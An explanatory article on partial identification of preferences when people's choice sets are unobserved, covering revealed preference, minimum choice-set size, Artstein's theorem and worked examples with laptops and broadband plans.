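# Partial identification of preferences when choice sets are unobserved and random in size

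## What a choice reveals when the options considered are unknown

Partial identification of preferences is an econometric method for inferring what people want from what they choose. When the data fit more than one answer, it gives a range instead of a single answer. For example, a shopper might buy laptop A from a website that also sells laptop B at the same price. The shopper may have compared the two and liked A better, or may never have seen B because it was on the second page of results. The sales record is the same either way, so an analyst who infers a preference for A is right if the shopper saw both laptops but may well be wrong if not.

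Economists distinguish two sets of options. The *feasible set*, D, contains all the options in the situation, and the analyst knows it; here it is the website's catalogue. The *choice set*, C, contains the options a given person actually chooses from. It may be all of D or a small part of it, and it can differ from one person to the next. When attention limits the choice set, many writers call it a *consideration set*.

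The usual link between options and choices is the *random utility model*. Each person assigns a number, called a utility, to every option and picks the option with the highest utility in their choice set. The word "random" refers to the variation in utilities across people, who need not choose at random. The analyst wants to learn the distribution of these utilities. The classic treatment is McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that economists usually cite by its 1974 printing.

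Only the order of the utilities affects what a person picks, so rankings can replace utilities. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, illustrate this with three makes of car: GM, Ford and Chrysler. Three makes allow six rankings, and the *preference distribution* lists the share of the population that holds each one. If everyone chooses among all three makes, Ford's share of sales equals the sum of the population shares for the two rankings that put Ford first. The number of rankings rises to 24 with four options and 120 with five.

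*Revealed preference* is the inference from choices to rankings. A buyer who chooses a Ford when her choice set also contains a GM and a Chrysler shows that she ranks the Ford above both. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) observe in *Revealed Attention* that the standard argument tacitly assumes people consider every feasible option, and that research in marketing and psychology has established that shoppers often do not.

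How much a choice reveals depends on C, the set of options the person considered. If C is the whole feasible set, the choice reveals the person's favourite among all feasible options. If C contains only one option, the person chooses it whatever their preferences, so the choice reveals nothing about them. Otherwise, the person ranks the chosen option above the others in C, but the analyst does not know which options those are. Block and Marschak raised the single-option case in 1960. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin 2016) builds its review of the economics of attention on their observation that ordinary choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive.

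### Why the choice set goes unrecorded

Sometimes the choice set is a matter of fact that the data omit. In an example from Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, a data set may show which college a student attends but not which colleges admitted her. Likewise, a study of commuting may have no record that the trains were not running that day, and a shop's till records do not show which goods had sold out. In cases like these, somebody could have collected the missing information, and an analyst can sometimes still recover it from admission letters or stock lists.

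In other cases the choice set consists of the options the chooser had in mind. Nobody who buys a computer knows of every model on sale, and sales records don't list the models each buyer knew. People consider only some of the options because search takes time, they are loyal to particular brands, or long menus tire them. Barseghyan and colleagues mention households that stay with their old electricity supplier. An analyst cannot tell whether such a household compared the rival suppliers or never considered them. A survey can ask people what they considered, but the answers depend on their memory.

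The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A reminder may help the household that never thought of switching, but it does nothing for a student whom the college turned down. The distinction matters much less for inferring preferences from choices, because in both cases the data don't show which options the person could have chosen and considered. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) therefore treats the two cases as a single problem.

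### Two accounts of the same sales

An example with three laptops, A, B and C, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose A has 50% of sales, B 30% and C 20%, and every buyer belongs to one of three groups. The table gives two possible preference distributions.

| Ranking, best to worst | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 30% | 60% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 20% |

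In the first account, everyone sees all three laptops and buys their favourite, so 50% of visitors buy A, 30% buy B and 20% buy C because those are the shares who rank each laptop first. In the second account, 20% rank A first, 60% rank B first and 20% rank C first, but half of the visitors never see B. Those who rank A or C first still buy their favourite. Half of those who rank B first see it and buy it, and the other half buy A instead. A again sells to 50% of visitors (20% plus 30%), B to 30% and C to 20%.

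The two accounts fit the sales equally well, so economists call them *observationally equivalent*. But they differ on which laptop most people like best, and on what would happen if the website moved B to the top of its front page, where nobody could miss it. Sales would stay the same under the first account, while B's share would double to 60% under the second. The second account doesn't require any link between tastes and attention. Visitors miss B at the same rate whatever they like, and everyone has at least two laptops to choose from.

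Charles Manski gave the problem its general form in 1977. In his formulation each person draws a choice set from a distribution that the analyst does not know, and then picks the best option in it. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, set out the resulting equation, which in its simplest form is

Pr(j) = Σ Pr(C) × Pr(j | C), summed over all choice sets C that contain option j.

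The data supply the left-hand side, the share of people who choose j. Both factors on the right are unknown, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. There is a further complication in the second factor, since Pr(j | C) describes the people who happen to have the choice set C, and their tastes may differ from everyone else's. Molinari gives the example of school choice, where a family's religious convictions may shape both which schools it likes and which schools it looks at. Barseghyan and colleagues make room for this by letting the distribution of choice sets vary with a person's tastes. Put in terms of rankings, their version amounts to

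The probability that option j is chosen is Pr(j) = Σ p(r) × F(C | r), where p(r) is the probability of ranking r and F(C | r) is the probability of choice set C given that ranking. The sum is over all pairs of r and C in which j is the best option in C according to r.

Here p(r) is the share of people with ranking r, and F(C | r) is the probability that a person with that ranking has choice set C. Sales alone cannot determine p and F because there are too many unknowns. Three laptops can be ranked in six ways, and they form four choice sets of two or more laptops. Since the shares must sum to one, as must the probabilities for each ranking, the preference distribution has 5 free numbers and the distributions of choice sets have 18, while the sales figures provide only two.

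Knowing the choice sets fully would remove the 18 but might still leave a gap. Sher and colleagues prove that with four or more options, more than one preference distribution is in general compatible with the choice shares, even when the shares from every possible choice set are known. McFadden's approach reaches a single answer by restricting the form of utility and how it varies across people, and it assumes the choice sets are observed.

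When choice sets are not observed, researchers most often assume that everyone chooses from the whole feasible set or from some known part of it. Crawford and colleagues used a simulation to measure the bias this assumption can cause. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from at most five products and who all placed a weight of 2 on a product characteristic. They then fitted a logit, the standard random utility model in this field, assuming that everyone could choose from all five products. When that was true, the estimated weight was almost exactly right. When 10% of the people were missing one product, selected at random, the estimate was too low by 0.22 on average. When 30% had only two products to choose from, it was too low by 1.14, more than half of the true weight.

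The estimated weight on quality is too low because the model cannot distinguish a person who takes a poor product because the good ones are missing from a person who cares little about quality. A more flexible logit, which lets the weight differ from person to person, got the average weight nearly right in the 10% case. But it also estimated a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the weights, even though everybody in the population had the same weight, because it attributed the effects of missing products to differences in taste.

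### A range of answers

The alternative is to report every answer that the data allow. A parameter is *point identified* if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. It is *partially identified* if they rule out some values but still allow more than one. Molinari explains the idea with a problem that Manski studied in 1989, which is easier because it doesn't involve choice sets. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know what share have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the people they interviewed.

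Suppose researchers find 80% of the people in a sample, and half of those they find have a home. Then 40% of the sample have a home, 40% do not, and the status of the remaining 20% is unknown. The share with a home could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing people has one, to 60%, if all of them do. This interval is the *sharp identification region*, the set of all values consistent with the data and the assumptions.

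To get a single number, the researchers could assume that the missing people resemble the people they found, which gives 50%. The data can't contradict or support this assumption, and people with a new home may well be easier to trace.

An *outer region* contains the sharp region and may also contain values that the data could have excluded. A researcher who counted the people found in homes but forgot to count those found without one would conclude that the share with homes lies between 40% and 100%. That range is correct but wider than it would be if the researcher had used all the data. Molinari notes that outer regions are often much easier to work out and are sometimes enough to answer the question at hand, such as whether a policy does any harm. However, they give weaker predictions and make it harder to notice that the model is wrong.

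An analyst can easily end up with an outer region by accident, even when each bound is as tight as possible. In another of Molinari's examples, the analyst observes two-thirds of a population, and in that group the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 3. For each level of the outcome, the analyst can work out the lowest and highest possible share of the whole population at or below that level. Molinari constructs a distribution that respects all of these limits but puts only one-ninth of the population between 1 and 2. This cannot be the true distribution, because the observed people between 1 and 2 already make up two-ninths of the population. The limits apply to each level separately, so they leave out information in the data about the share of people between two levels.

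The same terms apply to the laptop example, where the choice set is missing rather than the outcome. Suppose everyone sees A and C, some people may not see B, and only the three rankings in the table occur. The 30% who buy B must then rank it first, and buyers of C must rank C first. Buyers of A may rank either A or B first, so the share who rank B first can be anything from 30% to 80%, and this interval is sharp. If the analyst allows all six rankings, the upper end rises to 100%, because buyers of C might also have preferred a laptop B that they never saw. The narrower interval therefore depends partly on an assumption about tastes, and a reader who doubts that assumption can compare the two intervals to see its effect.

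Barseghyan and colleagues define the sharp region for choice data as the set of preference distributions that, combined with some admissible pattern of choice sets, reproduce the observed choices. The analyst decides which patterns are admissible. Barseghyan and colleagues' core restriction is only that every choice set contains at least some known number of options.

More data of the same kind do not shrink the region. A larger sample reduces a different error, the one that comes from observing a few hundred people instead of everyone. With ten million sales, the website would know its market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% almost without error, but both accounts in the table would still fit them exactly. Likewise, if the survey sought a hundred times as many homeless people and again could not find a fifth of them, the interval would stay at 40% to 60%. Molinari points out that data of a different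 and better type do help. Interviewers could trace more of the missing people. The website could log which laptops appeared on each visitor's screen, or put B on the front page for a week and see whether its share stays at 30%.

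## Bounds on preferences from a minimum number of options considered

Barseghyan and colleagues write κ for the minimum size of a choice set, which the analyst knows and which is at least 2. If the feasible set has |D| options, each person's choice set omits at most |D| − κ of them. The analyst need not know which options are missing, how often or why.

Barseghyan and colleagues let choice sets depend on tastes in any way. A risk-averse driver, for example, may never ask an insurer for a quote with a high deductible, the part of a repair bill the driver pays. The usual assumption that everyone chooses from the whole feasible set is the special case κ = |D|.

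Barseghyan and colleagues do restrict preferences. Their main result assumes that the analyst knows the form of the utility function and of the distribution of tastes, and has to learn only a limited number of parameters. They remark that the result also holds without a parametric form, but they use one to keep the computation manageable and because most available methods for dealing with sampling error require it.

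### The set of possible choices

An analyst who knew a person's preferences but not the choice set could not predict what the person would choose, but could list every option the person might choose. This list, the *set of possible choices* D*, contains each option that is the best in some choice set of at least κ options.

Checking every such choice set would take a long time, but the analyst can find all of D* by checking only those with exactly κ options. This follows from Sen's *property α*, under which an option that is best in a set is also best in any subset that contains it. If a Ford is the best of six cars for some buyer, it is also the best of any three of those six that include the Ford. So if a person would choose an option from a choice set with more than κ options, the analyst can remove other options until only κ remain, and the person would still choose the same one.

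An option can be the best of κ options only if the person ranks at least κ − 1 options below it. The option in place r of the person's ranking has |D| − r options below it, so only the top |D| − κ + 1 options meet this condition. Each of these is best in an admissible choice set that contains it and κ − 1 options the person likes less. D* therefore consists of the person's top |D| − κ + 1 options.

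With five options, for instance, D* contains the best three if κ = 3 and only the favourite if κ = 5. Ties can make D* larger. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Supplement to "Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences"*, mention a case with five options and κ = 4 in which three options tie for first place, so D* contains all three instead of two. Their results still hold with ties, but the rest of this section assumes there are none.

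### An example with four options

Suppose a company sells four broadband plans, from c1, the fastest and most expensive, to c4, the slowest and cheapest, and that 30% of its customers have c1, 40% have c2, 20% have c3 and 10% have c4. Every customer considered at least three of the plans, so κ = 3 and D* contains each customer's two best plans. Each customer takes their favourite plan if it is in their choice set and their second-best otherwise.

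Four plans form six pairs, but if customers differ just in how much they will pay for speed, only three of those pairs can be a customer's two best plans. Barseghyan and colleagues prove a general version of this result under two conditions. For any two plans, there must be a single level of taste for speed above which people prefer the faster plan and below which they prefer the slower one. Each plan must also be the favourite at some level of taste.

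For example, c1 and c3 cannot be a customer's two best plans, because that customer would have to rank c2 below both. People prefer c2 to c1 if their taste for speed is below some level, and they prefer c2 to c3 if it is above some other level. Since c2 is the favourite at some level of taste, these two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible taste. Everyone therefore prefers c2 to at least one of c1 and c3. The same reasoning rules out the pairs {c1, c4} and {c2, c4}.

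The remaining pairs are {c1, c2}, {c2, c3} and {c3, c4}. Let p, q and r be the shares of customers whose two best plans are the first, second and third pair, so p + q + r = 1. The company knows how many customers have each plan and wants to learn p, q and r.

These shares are less detailed than a full preference distribution. Customers in the {c1, c2} group may like c1 best or c2 best, and either kind could end up with either plan. Even if 30% of customers have c1, all of them might have preferred c2 but not noticed it. An analyst who wants to know how many people rank c1 first needs more information. Price changes can help if the analyst knows how price enters utility, because a single distribution of tastes then has to fit the choices at every set of prices.

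### When the other options change the ranking

Property α can fail when a person's liking for one option depends on which others are on the list. A well-known case is the *attraction effect*, in which an option sells better after the seller adds a similar but clearly worse one. Few buyers choose the worse option, called the decoy, but it makes the option it resembles look good.

Suppose a customer ranks the four plans in the order c1, c2, c3, c4, and her choice set is {c2, c3, c4}. She should take c2, but c4 costs only a little less than c3 and is much slower, so c3 looks like a bargain and she takes it. Her D* is {c1, c2}, but an analyst who relies on property α will conclude that c3 is one of her two best plans. If a fifth of the customers took c3 for this reason, the analyst would infer that at least a fifth have c3 among their two best plans, when possibly none do.

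The error is the claim that D* consists of the best |D| − κ + 1 options. An analyst with a theory of how decoys change people's tastes could still list the options a person might choose from each admissible choice set. The list could be longer, and the analyst might have to check choice sets with more than κ options to find it. The inequalities derived below would apply to the new list in the same way but would rule out less.

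A decoy can also change which options the customer considers. If c4 caused her to overlook c2, she would choose c3 from {c3, c4}, and property α would hold. But that choice set has only two options, so the assumption that κ = 3 would fail. The analyst sees only that she chose c3 and cannot tell which of the two assumptions failed.

### From possible choices to inequalities

Economists call a model *complete* if it predicts a single outcome for a person once all their characteristics, observed and unobserved, are fixed. The model here is *incomplete* because a customer in the {c1, c2} group may take either plan. Incomplete models also arise in the study of competition. If a town has room for one supermarket and two chains are considering opening one, economic theory may allow either chain to enter without predicting which one will. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*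 (2025) covers both cases in one framework, where the model may leave unspecified how firms settle on an outcome or how people form their choice sets.

Molinari works through the case of people missing at most one option, as the broadband customers are. A customer who takes c1 must belong to the {c1, c2} group, and one who takes c4 to the {c3, c4} group. A customer who takes c2 could belong to {c1, c2} or {c2, c3}, and one who takes c3 to {c2, c3} or {c3, c4}.

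To complete the model, the analyst would have to specify how likely each choice set is at every level of taste. Since taste varies continuously, this would add infinitely many unknowns. Barseghyan and colleagues avoid them by working with D* directly.

Take any group of options K, which they call a *test set*. A person can choose an option from K only if D* contains at least one option in K. The share of people who choose from K therefore cannot exceed the share whose D* contains an option in K. This second share is the *hitting probability*, T(K), which mathematicians call the capacity functional. In symbols,

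Pr(d in K) ≤ T(K),

where d is the option a person chooses. The data supply the left-hand side, and the right-hand side depends on the preference distribution that the analyst is testing. If the inequality fails for some K, that preference distribution cannot be the true one.

For single plans, this gives four inequalities in the broadband example.

| Plan | Observed share | Who could have chosen it | Inequality | Implication |
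|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.30 | {c1, c2} | 0.30 ≤ p | p is at least 0.30 |
| c2 | 0.40 | {c1, c2} and {c2, c3} | 0.40 ≤ p + q | r is at most 0.60 |
| c3 | 0.20 | {c2, c3} and {c3, c4} | 0.20 ≤ q + r | p is at most 0.80 |
| c4 | 0.10 | {c3, c4} | 0.10 ≤ r | r is at least 0.10 |

So p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and r lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The company has learned that the two fastest plans are the top two choices of at least 30% of its customers, without finding out which plans anyone considered. But these bounds describe an outer region, because they leave out the inequalities for pairs of plans.

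### Artstein's theorem

The argument so far shows that the true preference distribution satisfies every inequality, but not that every distribution satisfying them could be the true one. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) notes that, in the same kind of result for games, the inequalities follow immediately from the model and the converse is the substantive part. Zvi Artstein proved this converse in 1983.

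With a finite number of options, Artstein's theorem applies to any observed shares and any distribution of D* in the population. Each person can be assigned an option from their own D*, with the assigned options matching the observed shares exactly, if and only if Pr(d in K) ≤ T(K) for every group K.

Many papers write the condition the other way round, requiring the share of people who choose from a group A to be at least as large as the share whose D* lies entirely inside A, because those people must choose from A. For A = {c2, c3, c4}, the condition is 0.70 ≥ q + r. Since p + q + r = 1, this is the same as 0.30 ≤ p, the inequality for c1. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) calls Artstein's inequality the central device for deriving sharp restrictions in incomplete models, and credits Galichon and Henry with introducing it to this part of econometrics in 2011.

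The theorem has a simple proof when the number of options is finite. Suppose each possible D* has a tank, which holds an amount of water equal to the share of people with that D*. A finite number of tanks is enough even if tastes vary continuously, because D* can take only a finite number of forms. Each option has a bucket with a capacity equal to the option's observed share. A pipe runs from a tank to a bucket if the bucket's option belongs to that tank's D*. The tanks hold one unit of water in total, and the buckets have room for one unit. The question is whether the water can fill every bucket.

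A distribution of preferences can explain the observed choices only if Pr(d in K) ≤ T(K) for every group of options K. Here Pr(d in K) is the share of people who choose an option in K, and T(K) is the share who could choose one, given their preferences and the minimum number of options they consider. Everyone who chooses from K must be among those who could, so the first share cannot exceed the second.

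Now suppose the inequality holds for every K. We send as much water as possible into the buckets, and suppose that one bucket, b, is still not full. Every tank with a pipe to b must be empty, since any water left in it could flow into b. Some of these tanks may also have sent water to other buckets. We start a list with b and add those other buckets.

Every tank with a pipe to a bucket on the list must also be empty. If one still had water, that water could replace some of the water in a listed bucket, and the replaced water could go to b, either directly or through a chain of similar swaps. The buckets would then hold more water than before, which is impossible because they already held as much as they could get. We then add to the list every bucket that these tanks have supplied, and repeat the step until the list stops growing.

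Let K be the final list. Every tank with a pipe to K has sent all of its water into K, so the buckets in K contain exactly T(K). But b is not full, so the capacity of K is greater than T(K), which contradicts the inequality for K. The water therefore fills every bucket.

In the broadband example, suppose the analyst tests p = 0.4, q = 0.4 and r = 0.2. The {c1, c2} tank sends 0.3 to c1 and 0.1 to c2. The {c3, c4} tank sends 0.1 to c4 and 0.1 to c3. Buckets c2 and c3 still need 0.3 and 0.1, and the {c2, c3} tank holds exactly the 0.4 required, so these values are compatible with the company's records. A value of p = 0.2 would not be compatible, because only 0.2 units of water could reach c1, which needs 0.3.

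### The region for preferences

Barseghyan and colleagues apply Artstein's theorem to the set of possible choices. Their Theorem 3.1 describes the sharp identification region as the set of preference distributions for which

Pr(d in K) ≤ T(K) for every group K with fewer than κ options.

If people face different prices or differ in other observed ways, the inequalities must hold separately for each combination of prices and characteristics. A preference distribution that fits the choices of customers in one town may violate the inequalities in another town where the fast plans cost more.

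Groups of κ or more options add no restriction on preferences. Each person's D* leaves out only the κ − 1 options that the person likes least, so any group of κ or more must include at least one option in D*. T(K) is then 1, and the bound always holds because no share can exceed 1. In the broadband example, D* leaves out two plans, so any group of three includes at least one of each customer's two best plans.

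The region is sharp because the analyst can convert the flow of people to options back into choice sets. Each option in a person's D* is, by definition, the best one in some choice set of at least κ options, so the analyst can suppose that a person whom the flow assigns to that option had that choice set. The resulting choice sets are admissible and reproduce the observed shares, as membership of the sharp region requires.

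For p = 0.4, q = 0.4 and r = 0.2, one such pattern is the following. Everyone in the {c1, c2} group likes c1 best. Three-quarters of them consider all four plans and take c1, and the rest take c2 from {c2, c3, c4}. Everyone in the {c2, c3} group likes c2 best. Three-quarters of them consider all four plans and take c2, and the rest take c3 from {c1, c3, c4}. Everyone in the {c3, c4} group likes c4 best. Half of them take c4, and the rest take c3 from {c1, c2, c3}.

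In this pattern, anyone missing a plan is missing their favourite. The assumptions permit this because choice sets may depend on preferences in any way. An analyst who believed that attention was unrelated to taste would reject this pattern and might find that no other pattern fits these values of p, q and r. The region could then be smaller, but only because of an assumption about attention that sales records alone may not be able to test.

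### How many inequalities to check

The number of test sets can be a serious practical problem. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) notes that Artstein's theorem gives 2^m − 1 inequalities when there are m possible outcomes, and that their number is the main difficulty in using it. Twenty options give 1,048,575 inequalities, but under Theorem 3.1 with κ = 3, an analyst would need only those for the 20 single options and the 190 pairs.

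*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) defines a *core determining class* as a shorter list of test sets whose inequalities imply all the others. The groups with fewer than κ options form one such list, though not always the shortest. If even the short list is too long, an analyst can leave out some of the inequalities, as *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* does for games, and obtain an outer region.

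Barseghyan and colleagues also give an equivalent test that avoids listing the groups. The test assigns each option a score, which can be any number. It then compares the average score of the options people actually chose with the average if each person had picked the highest-scoring option in their D*. People choose from D*, so the actual average can't be higher. If a computer finds scores for which it is higher, the preference distribution is wrong. If no such scores exist, the distribution belongs to the sharp region.

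Giving a score of 1 to the options in K and 0 to the rest turns this comparison back into Pr(d in K) ≤ T(K). Allowing other scores makes the search a convex optimisation problem with only |D| variables, one for each option, which standard software can solve without going through the inequalities one by one.

### Where κ comes from

The value of κ can come from information about the setting or from an assumption. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies that collected information on choice sets directly. Researchers have used surveys of brand awareness among coffee buyers, records of the websites people visited before buying books, surveys of the car insurance quotes people obtained, and periodic records of the stock in vending machines.

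Evidence of this kind could support a value of κ, but it has limits. The minimum must hold for every person, so knowing that people consider four options on average is not enough. A survey in which 2% of people considered only two options would contradict κ = 3. Stock records show what people could have bought but not what they noticed. An analyst who takes κ from such records has to assume that buyers considered at least κ of the items in the machine.

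Choice data can sometimes show that κ is too high. With κ = |D|, for example, everyone takes their favourite option. If a substantial share of people choose an option that is never anyone's favourite under the utility function, no preference distribution satisfies the inequalities and the region is empty. Barseghyan and colleagues studied car insurance with a feasible set of five deductibles. They chose κ = 3, the highest value consistent with their data, to stay as close as possible to the standard assumption that everyone considers all five.

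Choice data cannot show that κ is low enough. When κ falls, D* grows, so every preference distribution that fits with κ = 3 also fits with κ = 2. The insurance data are therefore equally consistent with some households having considered only two deductibles. The highest κ that the data do not reject gives the narrowest region, but relying on that region requires other grounds for believing that nobody considered fewer options.

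Setting κ lower than necessary leaves the bounds correct but wider than they need to be, while setting it too high may make them exclude the truth. Suppose some broadband customers chose c1 after comparing it only with c4, but would have preferred both c2 and c3 to c1. An analyst who assumed κ = 3 would count them in the {c1, c2} group, and the lower bound of 0.3 on p could then be wrong.

With κ = 2, D* contains each customer's three best plans. Given the ordering of the plans, these are either c1, c2 and c3 or c2, c3 and c4. Every customer could then have chosen c2 or c3, so the choices of the 60% who did give no information about their preferences. Customers who chose c1 have it among their three best plans, but it may be the third best, so the lower bound on p falls from 0.3 to 0. Only the 10% of customers who chose c4 definitely do not belong to the {c1, c2} group, so the upper bound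 is 0.9.

Barseghyan and colleagues found a similar loss of precision in a larger simulation. They generated choices by 100,000 households from 101 deductibles and let every household consider all of them, so any assumed minimum size up to 101 was correct. They computed the range of estimates for the average and the spread of risk aversion, with an allowance for sampling error. The range always included the true values, and it shrank substantially as they raised κ from 10 to 50 to 90. With κ = 10, D* contains a household's 92 best deductibles, so the model rules out little for any one household.

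With κ = 1, the data place no restrictions on preferences. A person's choice set might contain only the option they like least, so D* is the whole feasible set, T(K) is 1 for every group K, and all the inequalities hold for any preference distribution. The company's records would be compatible with every customer liking c4 best, since the 90% who took another plan might have had no alternative. The analyst can still learn something if a few people have only one option, provided that their share is known to be below some limit.

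## Why groups of options give tighter bounds than single options

The inequalities for single broadband plans put p, the share of customers whose two best plans are c1 and c2, between 0.3 and 0.8. They put r, the share whose two best plans are c3 and c4, between 0.1 and 0.6. Some combinations inside these limits, such as p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, could not have produced the company's records.

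This combination passes the test for each plan on its own. Under it, 40% of customers could have chosen c1, and 30% did. The corresponding figures are 50% and 40% for c2, 60% and 20% for c3, and 50% and 10% for c4. But half of the customers could have chosen only c3 or c4, so only the other half could have chosen c1 or c2. Since 70% of customers chose one of those two plans, the combination violates the inequality for the pair {c1, c2}.

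### Counting the same customer twice

Nobody has two plans, so the observed shares of separate plans add up. 30% of customers have c1 and 40% have c2, so 70% have one or the other. Hitting probabilities do not add up, because the same customer may be a possible buyer of both plans. In the combination above, T({c1}) is 0.4 and T({c2}) is 0.5, but T({c1, c2}) is 0.5 rather than 0.9, because the sum counts the customers in the {c1, c2} group twice.

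For any two groups of options K1 and K2,

T(K1 ∪ K2) = T(K1) + T(K2) − Pr(D* meets both),

where K1 ∪ K2 contains every option that is in either group, and D* meets a group if it contains at least one of the group's options. The last term is never negative, so T for the combined group is at most the sum of the separate values. Mathematicians call such a function *subadditive*.

If K1 and K2 have no option in common, adding their two inequalities gives Pr(d in K1 ∪ K2) ≤ T(K1) + T(K2). The inequality for the combined group gives a lower upper bound on the same probability, and the difference is the probability that D* contains at least one option from each group. The combined inequality therefore adds more information when there are more people for whom a choice from K1 and a choice from K2 were both possible.

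Summing T over the single options counts each person once for each option in their D*. The observed shares sum to 1, so the amount by which this total exceeds 1 shows how loose the separate tests are. In the broadband example, everyone's D* contains two plans, so the four hitting probabilities always sum to 2. With 101 options and κ = 10, the hitting probabilities sum to 92, so the single-option tests rule out very little.

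If everyone considers every option, D* contains only the favourite, and the hitting probabilities sum to 1. The observed shares also sum to 1, so if each hitting probability is at least as large as the corresponding share, the two must be equal. The single-option tests therefore already determine how many people like each option best. Groups matter because the analyst does not know which of several options a person would have chosen.

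Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015), in *Combinatorial approach to inference in partially identified incomplete structural models*, illustrate double counting with a game. Two partners each invest strongly, weakly or not at all, and the analyst sees only the outcome. Under some conditions, the model predicts for certain that the first partner stays out and the second invests weakly. Under others, it allows that outcome and two more. The probability of the first set of conditions can't exceed that outcome's observed share, and the probability of the second can't exceed the combined share of all three. A model could meet both limits exactly and still be wrong, because it would have counted the share of the common outcome twice.

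### What the pairs add in the broadband example

With κ = 3, the sharp region requires inequalities for single plans and for pairs. The table gives the pairs.

| Pair | Observed share | Hitting probability | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c1, c2} | 0.70 | p + q | r is at most 0.30 |
| {c3, c4} | 0.30 | q + r | p is at most 0.70 |
| {c1, c4} | 0.40 | p + r | q is at most 0.60 |
| {c1, c3} | 0.50 | 1 | none |
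| {c2, c3} | 0.60 | 1 | none |
| {c2, c4} | 0.50 | 1 | none |

The range for p narrows from 0.3–0.8 to 0.3–0.7, and the range for r narrows from 0.1–0.6 to 0.1–0.3. When plotted, the remaining combinations of p and r cover less than half the area of those that passed the single-plan tests. By Artstein's theorem, every remaining combination could have produced the company's records, so no further inequality can narrow the ranges.

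The company may care more about the share of customers who like c1 best. That share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. It would be 0 if everyone in the {c1, c2} group preferred c2. It would be 0.7 if that group made up 70% of customers and all of them preferred c1, which would mean that the 40% who took c2 had not considered c1. An analyst who assumed that everyone considered all four plans would report exactly 0.3.

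### Which groups an analyst can leave out

Only some of the inequalities in the example are needed to define the region. An inequality is *redundant* if it holds whenever the others on the list hold, so an analyst can drop it without changing the region.

The combined inequality for two separate groups, K1 and K2, is redundant if D* never contains options from both. In that case T(K1 ∪ K2) equals T(K1) + T(K2), so adding the inequalities for K1 and K2 gives the combined one. This happens with {c1, c4}, since no customer has both the fastest and the slowest plan among their two best. The limit of 0.6 on q therefore follows from the limits p ≥ 0.3 and r ≥ 0.1.

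The test for a larger group can also make the test for a smaller one redundant. Everyone who could choose c1 or c2 has c2 in their D*, so T({c2}) and T({c1, c2}) are both p + q. The observed share is 0.4 for c2 alone and 0.7 for the pair. If p + q is at least 0.7, it is also at least 0.4, so the test for c2 adds nothing. The test for {c3, c4} likewise makes the test for c3 redundant.

Barseghyan and colleagues turn part of this reasoning into a procedure, which is Theorem S1.1 in their supplement:

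1. List every group with fewer than κ options.
2. Remove each group that contains one of the |D| − κ + 1 best options at every level of taste. Its hitting probability is 1, so it cannot fail.
3. Go through the remaining pairs, then the groups of three, and so on up to groups of κ − 1. Remove a group if it splits into a single option and a smaller group, both still on the list, that D* never meets together.

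The broadband list starts with four single plans and six pairs. Step 2 removes {c1, c3}, {c2, c3} and {c2, c4}, and step 3 removes {c1, c4}. Six groups remain. The comparison with larger groups then removes c2 and c3, which leaves four inequalities:

- 0.30 ≤ p, for {c1}
- 0.70 ≤ p + q, for {c1, c2}
- 0.10 ≤ r, for {c4}
- 0.30 ≤ q + r, for {c3, c4}

These are the lower limit on p, the upper limit on r, the lower limit on r and the upper limit on p.

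### Options in a natural order

Each of the four groups above starts at one end of the range of plans. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that such groups are always enough if each possible D* consists of neighbouring options, as it does when people differ only in their taste for speed. The analyst then needs 2(κ − 1) groups, half starting from the fastest plan and half from the slowest.

In this case the whole region comes down to comparisons of cumulative sales. Each person's D* is a run of |D| − κ + 1 neighbouring options. Let s be the position at which the run starts, so s = 1 for the {c1, c2} group. For every m from 1 to κ − 1, the share of people with s ≤ m must lie between two observed shares:

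- at least the share who chose one of the first m options
- at most the share who chose one of the first m + |D| − κ options.

The lower limit holds because anyone who chose one of the first m options has a run that starts at or before position m. The upper limit holds because a run that starts at or before position m ends at or before position m + |D| − κ, and the person must choose from the run. For the broadband plans, m = 1 gives 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.7 and m = 2 gives 0.7 ≤ p + q ≤ 0.9.

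Six options with κ = 4 show why groups of other shapes add nothing. Everyone's D* is then a run of three.

The group {c1, c3} has a gap at c2. Any run of three that includes c2 also includes c1 or c3, so adding c2 to the group leaves T unchanged and cannot lower the observed share. The inequality for {c1, c2, c3} therefore implies the one for {c1, c3}. The gap in {c1, c4} is wider, and no run of three includes both options, so the inequality for this group is redundant given the separate inequalities for c1 and c4.

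A middle group such as {c3} has only two options before it. A run of three can miss c3 only by lying entirely after it, so T({c3}) equals T({c1, c2, c3}) and the larger group again makes the smaller one redundant. When a run fits on both sides of a middle group, the inequality for that group follows from adding the inequalities for two groups that reach the ends of the range. One limits how many people can have runs entirely before the middle group, and the other limits how many can have runs entirely after it.

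When there are many options, the analyst needs only a tiny fraction of the groups. With 101 options and κ = 90, for example, the analyst needs 178 of the about 2.5 × 10^30 groups with fewer than κ options.

The order has to come from the model of preferences, though, and real menus do not always have such an order. In the car insurance data, with κ = 3, there are 15 groups of one or two deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues needed six of these groups rather than the four that suffice in the ordered case, because the $200 deductible is almost never any household's favourite, which violates the conditions for that case. They checked the six groups at 65 combinations of price and accident risk, which gave 390 inequalities.

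### The shortest possible list

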